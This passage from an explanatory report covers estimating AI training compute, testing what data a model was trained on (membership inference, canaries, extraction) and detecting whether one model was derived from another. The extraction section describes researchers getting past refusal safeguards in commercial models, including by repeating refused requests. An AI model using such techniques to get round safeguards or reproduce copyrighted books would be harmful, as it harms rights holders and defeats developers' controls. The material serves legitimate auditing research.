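| 10 ("likely") | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 31 ("speculative") | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

These standards are demanding. Our World in Data reported that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database in early December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With an error factor of 3, that estimate would easily show that OpenAI crossed the Californian threshold, but with a factor of 31, a regulator could be only about 86% sure of it.

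Errors in the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D, are often not independent. Analysts who infer N from prices usually estimate D by multiplying N by an assumed number of tokens per weight, k. The formula for training compute then becomes C = 6kN², which squares any error factor in N. If N is uncertain by a factor of 3 and k by a factor of 2, C is uncertain by a factor of about 10. A regulator would then need an estimate of 10^27 operations to be 95% sure that training exceeded California's threshold of 10^26.

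The calculation also does not account for how rare very large training runs are. Few developers can afford one, so a surprisingly high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. A regulator should probably allow a somewhat larger margin than the table gives, especially if it picked the model because the estimate was high.

### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check such estimates for recent models. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading models, have no compute figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no leading model whose developer had directly reported its compute, and almost none from the past year with even a crude estimate. Ritchie wants companies to publish the figures, which they already have to know for regulatory reporting.

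Anthropic partly disclosed its training compute on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported this. "In many cases they used considerably less", according to the passage backslashN quoted on LessWrong. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said outsiders generally guessed too high, clarified on Twitter that the figure included reinforcement learning.

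The statement gives an upper limit for most of the year's models without identifying them. Nesov guessed that it covers Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0, but probably not Opus 5.5.

Nesov's revision shows how much an outsider's estimate can depend on assumptions about things the outsider cannot see. He had thought that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 series on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips using 8-bit numbers. If the true compute was a quarter of his estimate and the model had half as many active weights as he had assumed, serving it should have been cheaper than Anthropic's apparent margins suggested. To reconcile the costs with those margins, he would have had to lower his assumed utilisation during serving from 0.6–0.7 to about 0.3.

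Nesov instead spread the correction over several assumptions. He now guesses 25,000 chips, 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of about 0.4, along with lower figures for weights and tokens. An H100 performs about half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so half as many chips at half the speed give a quarter of the compute. This matches the reduction he gets from weights and tokens, but it doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because he chose the new assumptions to fit together.

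The disclosure doesn't refute Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic may have trained more efficiently in 2026, or released more small models. Nesov applied his correction to the whole Opus 4 series, but he was extrapolating for its earliest models. Epoch AI had few estimates for recent leading models, so the overestimates Anthropic had in mind were probably mostly informal guesses like Nesov's.

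### Compute that the released model doesn't reveal

Even exact values of N and D would give only the compute used for pretraining. A developer might use 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data. An analyst who applied 6ND to the pretraining text would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the developer was well below the Californian threshold. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which would exceed the threshold under a rule that counted all three uses. Because the omitted stages can only add to the total, a reliable figure for pretraining is a lower bound on total training compute.

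The compute used in reinforcement learning is hard to estimate because the model makes many attempts at each task, and each attempt uses compute even if the model learns nothing from it. Regulators can't infer the number of attempts from how much the model improved. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The article estimates that compute for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining.

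Separate reward models, which grade the attempts, also take compute to train and run, but customers never see them. The released model contains no record of runs that the developer abandoned before starting again.

The share of compute used to generate synthetic data varies widely. For Microsoft's phi-4, it was about 25% of the pretraining budget, which Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers describe as an extreme case. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the company that generated it wasn't the one that trained phi-4.

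With distillation, the omitted compute can be far larger than the part an analyst sees. In one form, a large "teacher" model processes the training text and a smaller "student" learns to match the probabilities it assigns. Suppose the teacher has ten times as many active weights as the student, and the developer trained both on the same number of tokens. If training the student takes 6 units of compute, running the teacher on the text takes another 20, at two operations per weight for each token. Training the teacher took 60, so the student's own training is only 7% of the total.

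Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5 in this way. If so, Opus 4.8's own training could have stayed below 10^26 operations while the model benefited from a much larger run. Whether the teacher's compute should count is a legal question. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers say current policies typically leave it out.

### Whether compute is a good trigger for regulation

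Training compute predicted capability better when the EU drafted its AI Act than it does now. Pretraining then took 90–99% of training compute, by the same article's estimate, and more pretraining reliably produced more capable models. Reasoning training has weakened that link. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Giving a model a web browser or a coding environment can also improve its results without any more training compute.

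But compute has practical advantages over capability tests. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. The article therefore defends compute thresholds as a way to choose which models to examine, rather than as a measure of how capable they are. Heim and Koessler also treat compute as a first filter, and want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. The strongest objections apply to rules that treat every model below the threshold as safe.

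McCandlish thinks California's threshold of 10^26 is now too high. According to IT之家, he said that this threshold alone could miss quite capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more Claude models. He thought it might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

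A lower threshold would make the largest models easier to classify from outside. An estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra would show that it exceeded 10^25, even if the estimate were too high by a factor of 31. The doubtful cases would then be smaller models, of which there are more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Having more doubtful cases is probably acceptable for a first filter, since examining a harmless model does less harm than overlooking a dangerous one. The lower threshold would be harder to justify if crossing it automatically brought heavy duties.

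Anthropic's disclosure also matters for proposals to control AI internationally by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN pointed to Plan A, which would publish algorithmic advances, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on the point at which dangerous capabilities appear. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

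Laboratories have begun to discuss pretraining loss as another way to limit training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed that each laboratory stop training at agreed levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better data and algorithms, which a count of operations doesn't capture. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and that stage accounted for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

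## Testing what data a model was trained on

Whether a developer complied with copyright and privacy law depends on which texts it used, and an estimate of training compute doesn't show that. An author may want to know whether a company trained its model on a particular novel. A regulator may want to know how much of the training data was computer code or Spanish text.

### Tests for a single text

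Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the text. The investigator calculates a score for the text and rejects the null hypothesis if the score is above a threshold.

The simplest score is the average log-probability that the model gives to the text's tokens. Training on a text raises this score, but predictable text also scores high. For example, a press release full of clichés that wasn't in the training data might score −2 per token, higher than a difficult poem that was in the data and scores −4. Better tests try to correct for difficulty. Some compare the score with how far a compression program can shrink the text. Others subtract the score that the text gets from a reference model, a second model that wasn't trained on it.

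Researchers often report a test's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but an accused developer should care more about how the test performs at a low false positive rate.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five membership inference methods on the open Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and public training data. No method reached an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. One reason is that developers train large models on enormous collections and use most of the text only about once, so a single document barely changes the weights. On models trained on repeated data, the methods worked better with each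 extra pass. Another reason is that texts overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in it.

The methods might also have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. For each attack they used 128 reference models, some trained with the text and some without it, and checked which group the target model resembled more. Under typical training conditions the AUC was never above 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Training for ten passes through the data raised it to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights.

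Even the test's most confident results contained many errors. Hayes and colleagues ran it on a pool of texts, half of which were in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts it most strongly identified as training data, 287 were not. Using this method on a commercial model would also mean training it another 128 times.

### Results from 2026

Newer methods haven't done much better. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with their training data. They matched the texts inside and outside the training data on quality, date and vocabulary where they could. The best methods, including the older one of comparing the score with the text's compressed size, had an average AUC of 0.68. Mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. Detection improved as models grew from 1 billion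 to 13 billion weights, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion.

For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into a model's training data. They then repeated the last main stage of pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens, for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. They compared the result with the original model, which had processed the same data in the same order except for the insertions.

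In 4,832 of these pairs, both documents were new to the model and Banaei and colleagues inserted one of them once. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the gains varied widely. At a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would catch 1% of the inserted documents, the test caught only 3.8%. A refined score that allows for random variation between tokens caught 8.8%. Without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6%.

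If 5% of the documents under investigation were in the training data, a test with a detection probability of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1% would be correct for only 17% of the documents it flagged. If half were in the training data, it would be correct for 79% of those it flagged.

Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. Repeated documents are also much easier to detect. The detection rate for arXiv papers rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each.

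Traces of a document fade as training continues. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning removed much less, with 89% of the average effect remaining after both models went through the institute's full recipe for these steps. This persistence matters because regulators usually test the finished chat model.

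### Why investigators can't know the false positive rate

The researchers could calculate these error rates because they knew what was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on your data, argue that nobody can do the same for a commercial model. The false positive rate for a text x is

FPR = Pr(the test flags x | the developer trained without x).

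To measure how often a test wrongly reports that a model was trained on particular data, x, an investigator would have to train many models on the developer's data with x removed and count how often the test still flagged x. The investigator doesn't have the data or the training method, and usually couldn't afford the computing power. The investigator has only one model to examine and doesn't know whether its developer used x.

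Researchers usually estimate the false positive rate by testing the same model on texts it can't have seen, such as news articles published after training, and counting the false alarms. But this rate can differ from the one for the disputed text, which is the share of models trained without that text that the test would still flag. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would still predict it unusually well, by luck, and that this never happens with the comparison articles. The investigator would measure a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for the disputed article is 50%.

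The comparison articles may also be harder to predict because they describe later events. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42. An investigator could instead compare articles from just before and just after the end of data collection. These would be more alike, but the official cut-off date isn't always accurate, and the developer may have collected a particular website's articles years earlier.

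Another suggested test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues use an imaginary example to show how this can fail. J. K. Rowling chooses her hero's name at random from a list and gets "Harry Potter" instead of "Leo Osborne". Years later, a developer removes every extract from the books before training a model. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because it has learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the books.

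*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical court case in which an auditor shows a judge that a test flags a sensitive record as training data. The company discredits this evidence by showing that the same test flags similar records it never used.

Banaei and colleagues found that arXiv papers they never inserted became about 4% more probable per token, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. A paper gained less, about 2%, from its own insertion. An investigator who compared the two models without a matched set of papers would therefore mostly measure the model's familiarity with the field.

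Zhang and colleagues say it is impossible to bound the false positive rate. That seems right for someone with black-box access, but too strong for a regulator with inside access. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model the institute had trained on the same data in a different random order worked almost as well as the exact twin, with an AUC of 0.745 compared with 0.767. A regulator could make a developer repeat the last stage of training several times without the disputed text, and measure how often the test gave a false positive. But a regulator with that much power could also inspect the training data, which would normally take much less work.

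### Testing a whole collection

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on large language models, but only when investigators combine many documents. A newspaper or a photo library can do this because it isn't limited to a single document.

The experiment with the twin model shows how quickly the evidence builds up. The average difference between an inserted document and its partner was 0.71 times the standard deviation of those differences. Averaging over n pairs reduces the random variation by a factor of √n. To get a detection probability of 80% at a false positive rate of 5%, an investigator needs

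n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3,

or 13 pairs. The 1.645 comes from the false positive rate and the 0.84 from the detection probability. If the investigator's only reference is the published version of the model from before the last stage, the ratio falls from 0.71 to 0.27 and the number of pairs rises to 87.

These numbers apply only if the comparison documents are similar to the documents being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted with Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly concluded that the papers were in the training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Using more papers wouldn't have helped, because the difference between the two kinds of text doesn't average out. A publisher would need a set of similar articles that the developer definitely didn't use, and few publishers hold back articles at random.

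### Planted strings and published datasets

A publisher can avoid the problem by adding a random string, called a canary, to its texts before anyone collects them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that attaches a random nine-digit number to each article, perhaps hidden in the page's code where only automated data collectors will find it. To test a model, the publisher compares the probability the model gives to the real number with the probabilities it gives to other numbers the publisher could have drawn.

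If there were N possible strings and the publisher makes an accusation only when the real one is among the model's k favourites, then

FPR ≤ k/N.

The publisher draws the string at random from N possible strings. If a model was never trained on that string, the chance that it is among the k strings the model ranks highest is at most k/N. With 1,000 possible strings, accusing a developer only when the string ranks in the top ten gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the developer's data or methods. The string must be meaningless, so that people don't discuss it elsewhere, as they do Harry Potter, and a model doesn't learn it from those discussions.

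Canaries can't help a writer whose book has already been circulating online for twenty years. Developers can also strip hidden text out of web pages, and a model may not retain a string it saw only once. The absence of a canary is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use the article.

Watermarks work on a similar principle. The publisher generates or rewrites text with a language model that slightly favours words from a secret, randomly chosen list. If another model trains on enough of this text, it starts to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this effect is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. That share may be realistic for fine-tuning, but Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so 5% would be 780 billion tokens.

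The order of a published dataset can sometimes serve as a ready-made canary. Oren and colleagues use this idea in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* to detect whether developers trained on the questions of public benchmarks. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that was never trained on the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The investigator calculates the model's log-probability for the whole file in the published order and in, say, 99 random shuffles. For such a model, the published order has only a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100.

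Oren and colleagues could detect a dataset of 1,000 examples in a model with 1.4 billion weights, even when the dataset appeared only a few times in the training data. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in the five public models they audited. But the test wouldn't detect a dataset if the developer had shuffled its questions before training, and it can't be used on a dataset in alphabetical or chronological order.

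### Extracting memorised text

The most persuasive evidence that a model was trained on a text is that it reproduces a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues give a rough formula for how often this would happen by chance. If an investigator tries P prompts and each could plausibly lead to U different continuations, all about equally likely, the false positive rate is at most about P/U. Even if a writer had only two reasonable choices for each of the next 50 tokens, there would be about 10^15 possible continuations. An investigator who tried 10,000 prompts would then have about a one in 100 billion chance of a false positive.

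A model's ability to reproduce a text doesn't show that it was trained on that text if the text has few plausible continuations, such as a standard contract clause or a list of consecutive numbers, or if the prompt already contains most of the answer. Extraction also doesn't show where the developer found the text. A famous paragraph from a book could have come from a review, though the whole book is unlikely to have.

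*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for memorisation of 200 books. Most models hadn't memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some completely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could produce almost the entire book verbatim.

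Commercial services are harder to test because developers train them to refuse such requests and often filter their answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to get round the safeguards. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

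| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't show which one memorised the most. They also chose books that Llama was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their attempts on the 13 books recovered no more than 10% of the text. As a check, they tried the method on a novel that came out in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting data, and it failed on all four models, as expected.

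### Why failed extraction proves nothing

A model may have memorised more of a book than it reproduces before refusing to continue. GPT-4.1 reproduced most of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and then refused to continue, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text by starting again at the beginning of each chapter and repeating requests that the model had refused. They describe their results as a loose lower bound on what the models have memorised.

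Refusals can hide memorised text from an investigator who only asks for it directly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) examined GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which all refuse to quote long passages from copyrighted books, and reports that fine-tuning can activate verbatim recall in such models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model may also reproduce a work with small changes when nobody can extract it verbatim. A search for exact matches would miss these near-copies.

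A developer can train on a text without the model memorising it at all. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 713 texts that their test had correctly identified as training data, and estimated how hard it would be to make the model reproduce them. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so an investigator who relied on extraction would have missed all 713.

Extracting data from a model is evidence that the model was trained on it, but failing to extract the data doesn't rule that out. So a failed attempt also doesn't confirm a developer's claim that it has deleted someone's data from a model.

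### Estimating the mix of languages and code

Regulators may care more about the overall make-up of the data than about any one text. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can provide evidence of that make-up. Developers usually build it by starting with single characters or bytes, merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token, then recounting the pairs and repeating. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes a token. The result is an ordered list of merge rules, which many developers publish even when they keep the weights private.

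In 2024 Hayase and colleagues showed how to work backwards from this list, in *Data Mixture Inference*. Each rule shows that one pair was at least as common as all the others at that point. Suppose the data contains only English and computer code, in unknown proportions, and samples of each give these counts per thousand characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| two spaces | 5 | 40 |
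| "th" | 30 | 4 |
| "()" | 0 | 20 |

If s is the share of code, two spaces occur 5(1 − s) + 40s times per thousand characters and "th" occurs 30(1 − s) + 4s times. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, they must be at least as common as "th", so s is at least 41%. If it merged "th" next, ahead of "()", which occurs 20s times, then 30(1 − s) + 4s is at least 20s, so s is at most 65%. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merge rules, which narrow the range much further. The samples never match the developer's data exactly, so Hayase and colleagues use a linear program to find the shares that violate these constraints least.

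"Data Mixture Inference" (Hayase et al., 2024) estimates the mix of data used to train a tokenizer from the order of its merge rules. The method was very accurate on tokenizers built from known mixtures. It estimated that about 60% of the data behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. A regulator could compare such estimates with the summary of training content that European law requires.

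But the estimate describes the data used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. A developer might include extra Hindi in the tokenizer's data so that the model handles Hindi efficiently, and then train mostly on English. It might also reuse an older tokenizer or adapt another company's. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta did the latter for Llama 3. A large mismatch with the developer's summary would justify asking questions, but it wouldn't show that the summary was false.

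### Approximating fine-tuning data from the weights

A regulator with white-box access to a model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning can find clues about the fine-tuning data. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows how fine-tuning changed each weight. The regulator can also calculate the gradient for any candidate document, which gives the direction in which training on that document would push the weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris et al., 2025) searches a large public collection for documents whose gradients best match the actual change in the weights.

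The method was tested by training a new model on the documents it selected. In sorting news stories into categories, a model trained on randomly chosen documents was right 65% of the time. Training on the selected documents raised this to 80%, compared with 88% for the real training data. The selected documents therefore provided much of the benefit of the real data.

The method doesn't show which documents the developer used. Many different sets of documents push the weights in nearly the same direction, and the method can only choose from the collection it searches. If a developer fine-tuned a model on private medical records, the method might return public web pages about the same diseases. Those pages could help a regulator work out what kind of data to look for in the developer's records, but they couldn't support an accusation that the developer had used any particular page.

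### Extraction as evidence in court

GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, essentially the same argument Zhang and colleagues make with their formula. The court held that both ChatGPT's answers and the lyrics memorised in the model could infringe copyright. Simple prompts produced the lyrics, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss the evidence as the product of an elaborate attack. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

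Two American courts found that training a language model on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Both courts noted that the authors hadn't produced compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the models may still have memorised them. Authors without such evidence need the developer's records, or a legal presumption that the developer used their work.

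The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. It held that a model contains a copy of a song if someone can get the original back out, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of the original. An English court had taken the opposite view in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages. The Munich court also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by circumventing its download restrictions. Extracting songs from the model couldn't have shown this on its own, because a song sounds the same wherever the developer got it.

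## Detecting whether a model was derived from another

A developer can avoid most of the cost of pretraining by building on another company's model. Doing so without permission can break a licence. The developer's own training figures also leave out the compute and data used to train the original model. Outsiders can seldom look up where a model came from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

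Two models may resemble each other because one developer fine-tuned the other's weights, because it trained a new model on the other's answers (distillation), or because both developers trained independently on similar data. A fine-tuned copy keeps most of the original's weights almost unchanged. A distilled model keeps none of them, so comparing weights can't reveal distillation, though the two models' answers may still be similar. Independent training can also produce similar answers, which is the main difficulty for any test that uses only answers.

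### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Two models that start from separate random draws shouldn't match weight for weight, even if they later train on the same text. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this to build a test with an exact false positive rate.

The layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, each with its own weights. Their order is arbitrary, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Because the starting weights are random and ordinary training treats all positions alike, the units were equally likely to end up in any order. As with the shuffled benchmark questions, a tester compares the second model's weights with the original's, first with the original's units in their real order and then in 99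 random shuffles. If the models are independent, the real order has only a 1% chance of giving the closest match, whatever data either developer used.

A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs occupy the same positions. Zhu and colleagues tried it on 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. Their p-values (the probability of a match this close between independent models) were below 10^-307, too small for the computer's number format. The developers of one related model had started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens. Two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starts showed no match.

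A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model's answers stay exactly the same, but its units no longer line up with the original's. Shuffling can hide a copy, but it can't cause an innocent developer to be accused. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the test for disguised copies. In many models, each layer has two tables of weights whose rows must stay in the same order. The tester pairs up the two models' units once using each table. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if one model is a disguised copy of the other, but they disagree if the models are independent.

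This version has no guaranteed false positive rate. It raised no false alarms on the 141 unrelated pairs, but with so few pairs the true rate could still be around 2%. It also still worked after some retraining. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced one layer's hidden units at a time with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job. The match with Llama 2 remained clear for all 32 layers. A developer who replaced every weight this way would in effect have distilled the model, and Zhu and colleagues count distilled models as independent.

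Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables that models use to turn tokens into numbers. When they added random noise as large as the weights, two models scored close to guessing on a standard knowledge test, but the method still found an almost perfect match. They also replaced one model's token table with a new one trained with a different tokenizer. The match disappeared at first but came back after about 3 billion tokens of training.

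Zhang and Goldstein also found that models started from the same random seed matched even when trained on different data. A match therefore establishes only a shared starting point. When two companies are involved, that almost always means derivation, but an investigator should still rule out a shared seed. A match also doesn't show which developer copied the other, or whether both started from a third model. Investigators need release dates or training records to determine that.

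Such comparisons can require little data. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100–300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes, and can also estimate the proportions of each model in a blend. It produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, and it does not name a parent when the estimated probability is between 50% and 90%. Bin Adil and Aamir accepted that the tool would miss some copies because they consider a false accusation worse.

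### Comparing answers

If a company keeps its weights private, a tester can only compare the models' answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short random prompts to the suspect model, its alleged parent and a set of control models that aren't its ancestors. They count how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's, and report derivation only if it matches the alleged parent's significantly more often than every control's.

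Suppose the suspect model agrees with the alleged parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The difference is about eight standard errors, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain it, but it could arise if the suspect and the alleged parent were trained on similar data that none of the controls shares.

On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the test's accusations were correct, and it caught 80–90% of derived models. Using more prompts caught more derived models but also produced more false accusations, because the test picked up slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls, 55% of accusations were correct on one set of models and fewer than 10% on another. When the testers named a single suspected parent in advance, nearly all accusations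 were correct. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test developers who try to hide a model's origin. *Stemma* (2026) needs the original's token scores but only text from the suspect, and it also assumes that nobody alters the answers to evade it.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the original model's training text to get an exact false positive rate. Developers normally shuffle this text at random. Traces of a text fade as training continues, so the tester checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to passages that the original processed later. An independent model has no systematic connection with that shuffle, even if its developer trained it on the same passages.

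The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect it clearly with enough passages. The p-value was at most 10^-8 for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. The test also revealed an error in public documentation. The developers of one Pythia model said they had trained it on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but its probabilities correlated with the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60.

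This test requires the accuser's own training text in the order it was used, which commercial developers rarely want to disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Further training also weakens the signal. After one OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the tester needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10^-4. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $256.

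### Agreement on wrong answers

Two independent models may both know when a bridge opened, but they're unlikely to invent the same wrong year. Li applies this idea to 400 of the hardest questions from the probe set for estimating model size. For each pair of models, Li takes the questions both answered wrongly and calculates how often they gave the same wrong answer. The figure was 56% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. For models from different companies with at least ten shared errors, the average was 2% and the median was zero.

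Li measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. Li treats a rate of 30% or more as a sign of shared weights, 10–30% as a sign of further training or distillation from a common ancestor, and less than 10% as a sign of separate training. Li set these thresholds by looking at the results, so their error rate is unknown. The samples are also small. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave no matching answers on 15 shared errors, which Li reads as separate training, but if their true rate of agreement were 15%, there would still be a 9% chance of seeing no matches. Mistakes in the answer key can also make unrelated models look related, because two models that both give the right answer would be counted as making the same error.

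Li also compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies. In a search that large, even a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 14 innocent pairs. GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave the same wrong answer to 32% of the 22 questions they both missed, which is only seven answers. Li thinks this deserves follow-up but doesn't rule out an innocent explanation.

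Some of the matches suggest distillation but don't identify a teacher. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 agreed with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max on 36–50% of shared errors, and it can't be a fine-tuned copy of all four. Li suggests Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs. Llama 3.1 70B matched models from several companies, probably because many developers used it to generate synthetic data.

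| Test | Access to the suspect | What the tester needs from the alleged parent | Could distillation trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Weights | No |
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Text answers | Text answers, plus those of control models | Yes |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Log-probabilities, or estimates of them from text | Training text in order | In principle |
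| Shared wrong answers (Li) | Text answers | Text answers | Yes |

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

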